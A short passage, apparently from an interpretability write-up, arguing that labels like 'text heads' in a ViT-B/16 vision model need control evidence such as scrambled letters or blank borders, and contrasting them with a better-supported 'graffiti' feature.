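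A unit's name also needs its own evidence. When Liu and colleagues scored heads using scrambled letters instead of words, the ranking hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98), so these heads seem to respond to the look of writing whether or not it is readable. In the same model, scores from a blank border predicted each head's effect on the attack about as well as scores from real text. Some of its "text heads" may therefore respond to anything added at the edge of a photograph. The graffiti feature's name is better supported, because the test used pictures that contained graffiti but no freight car.
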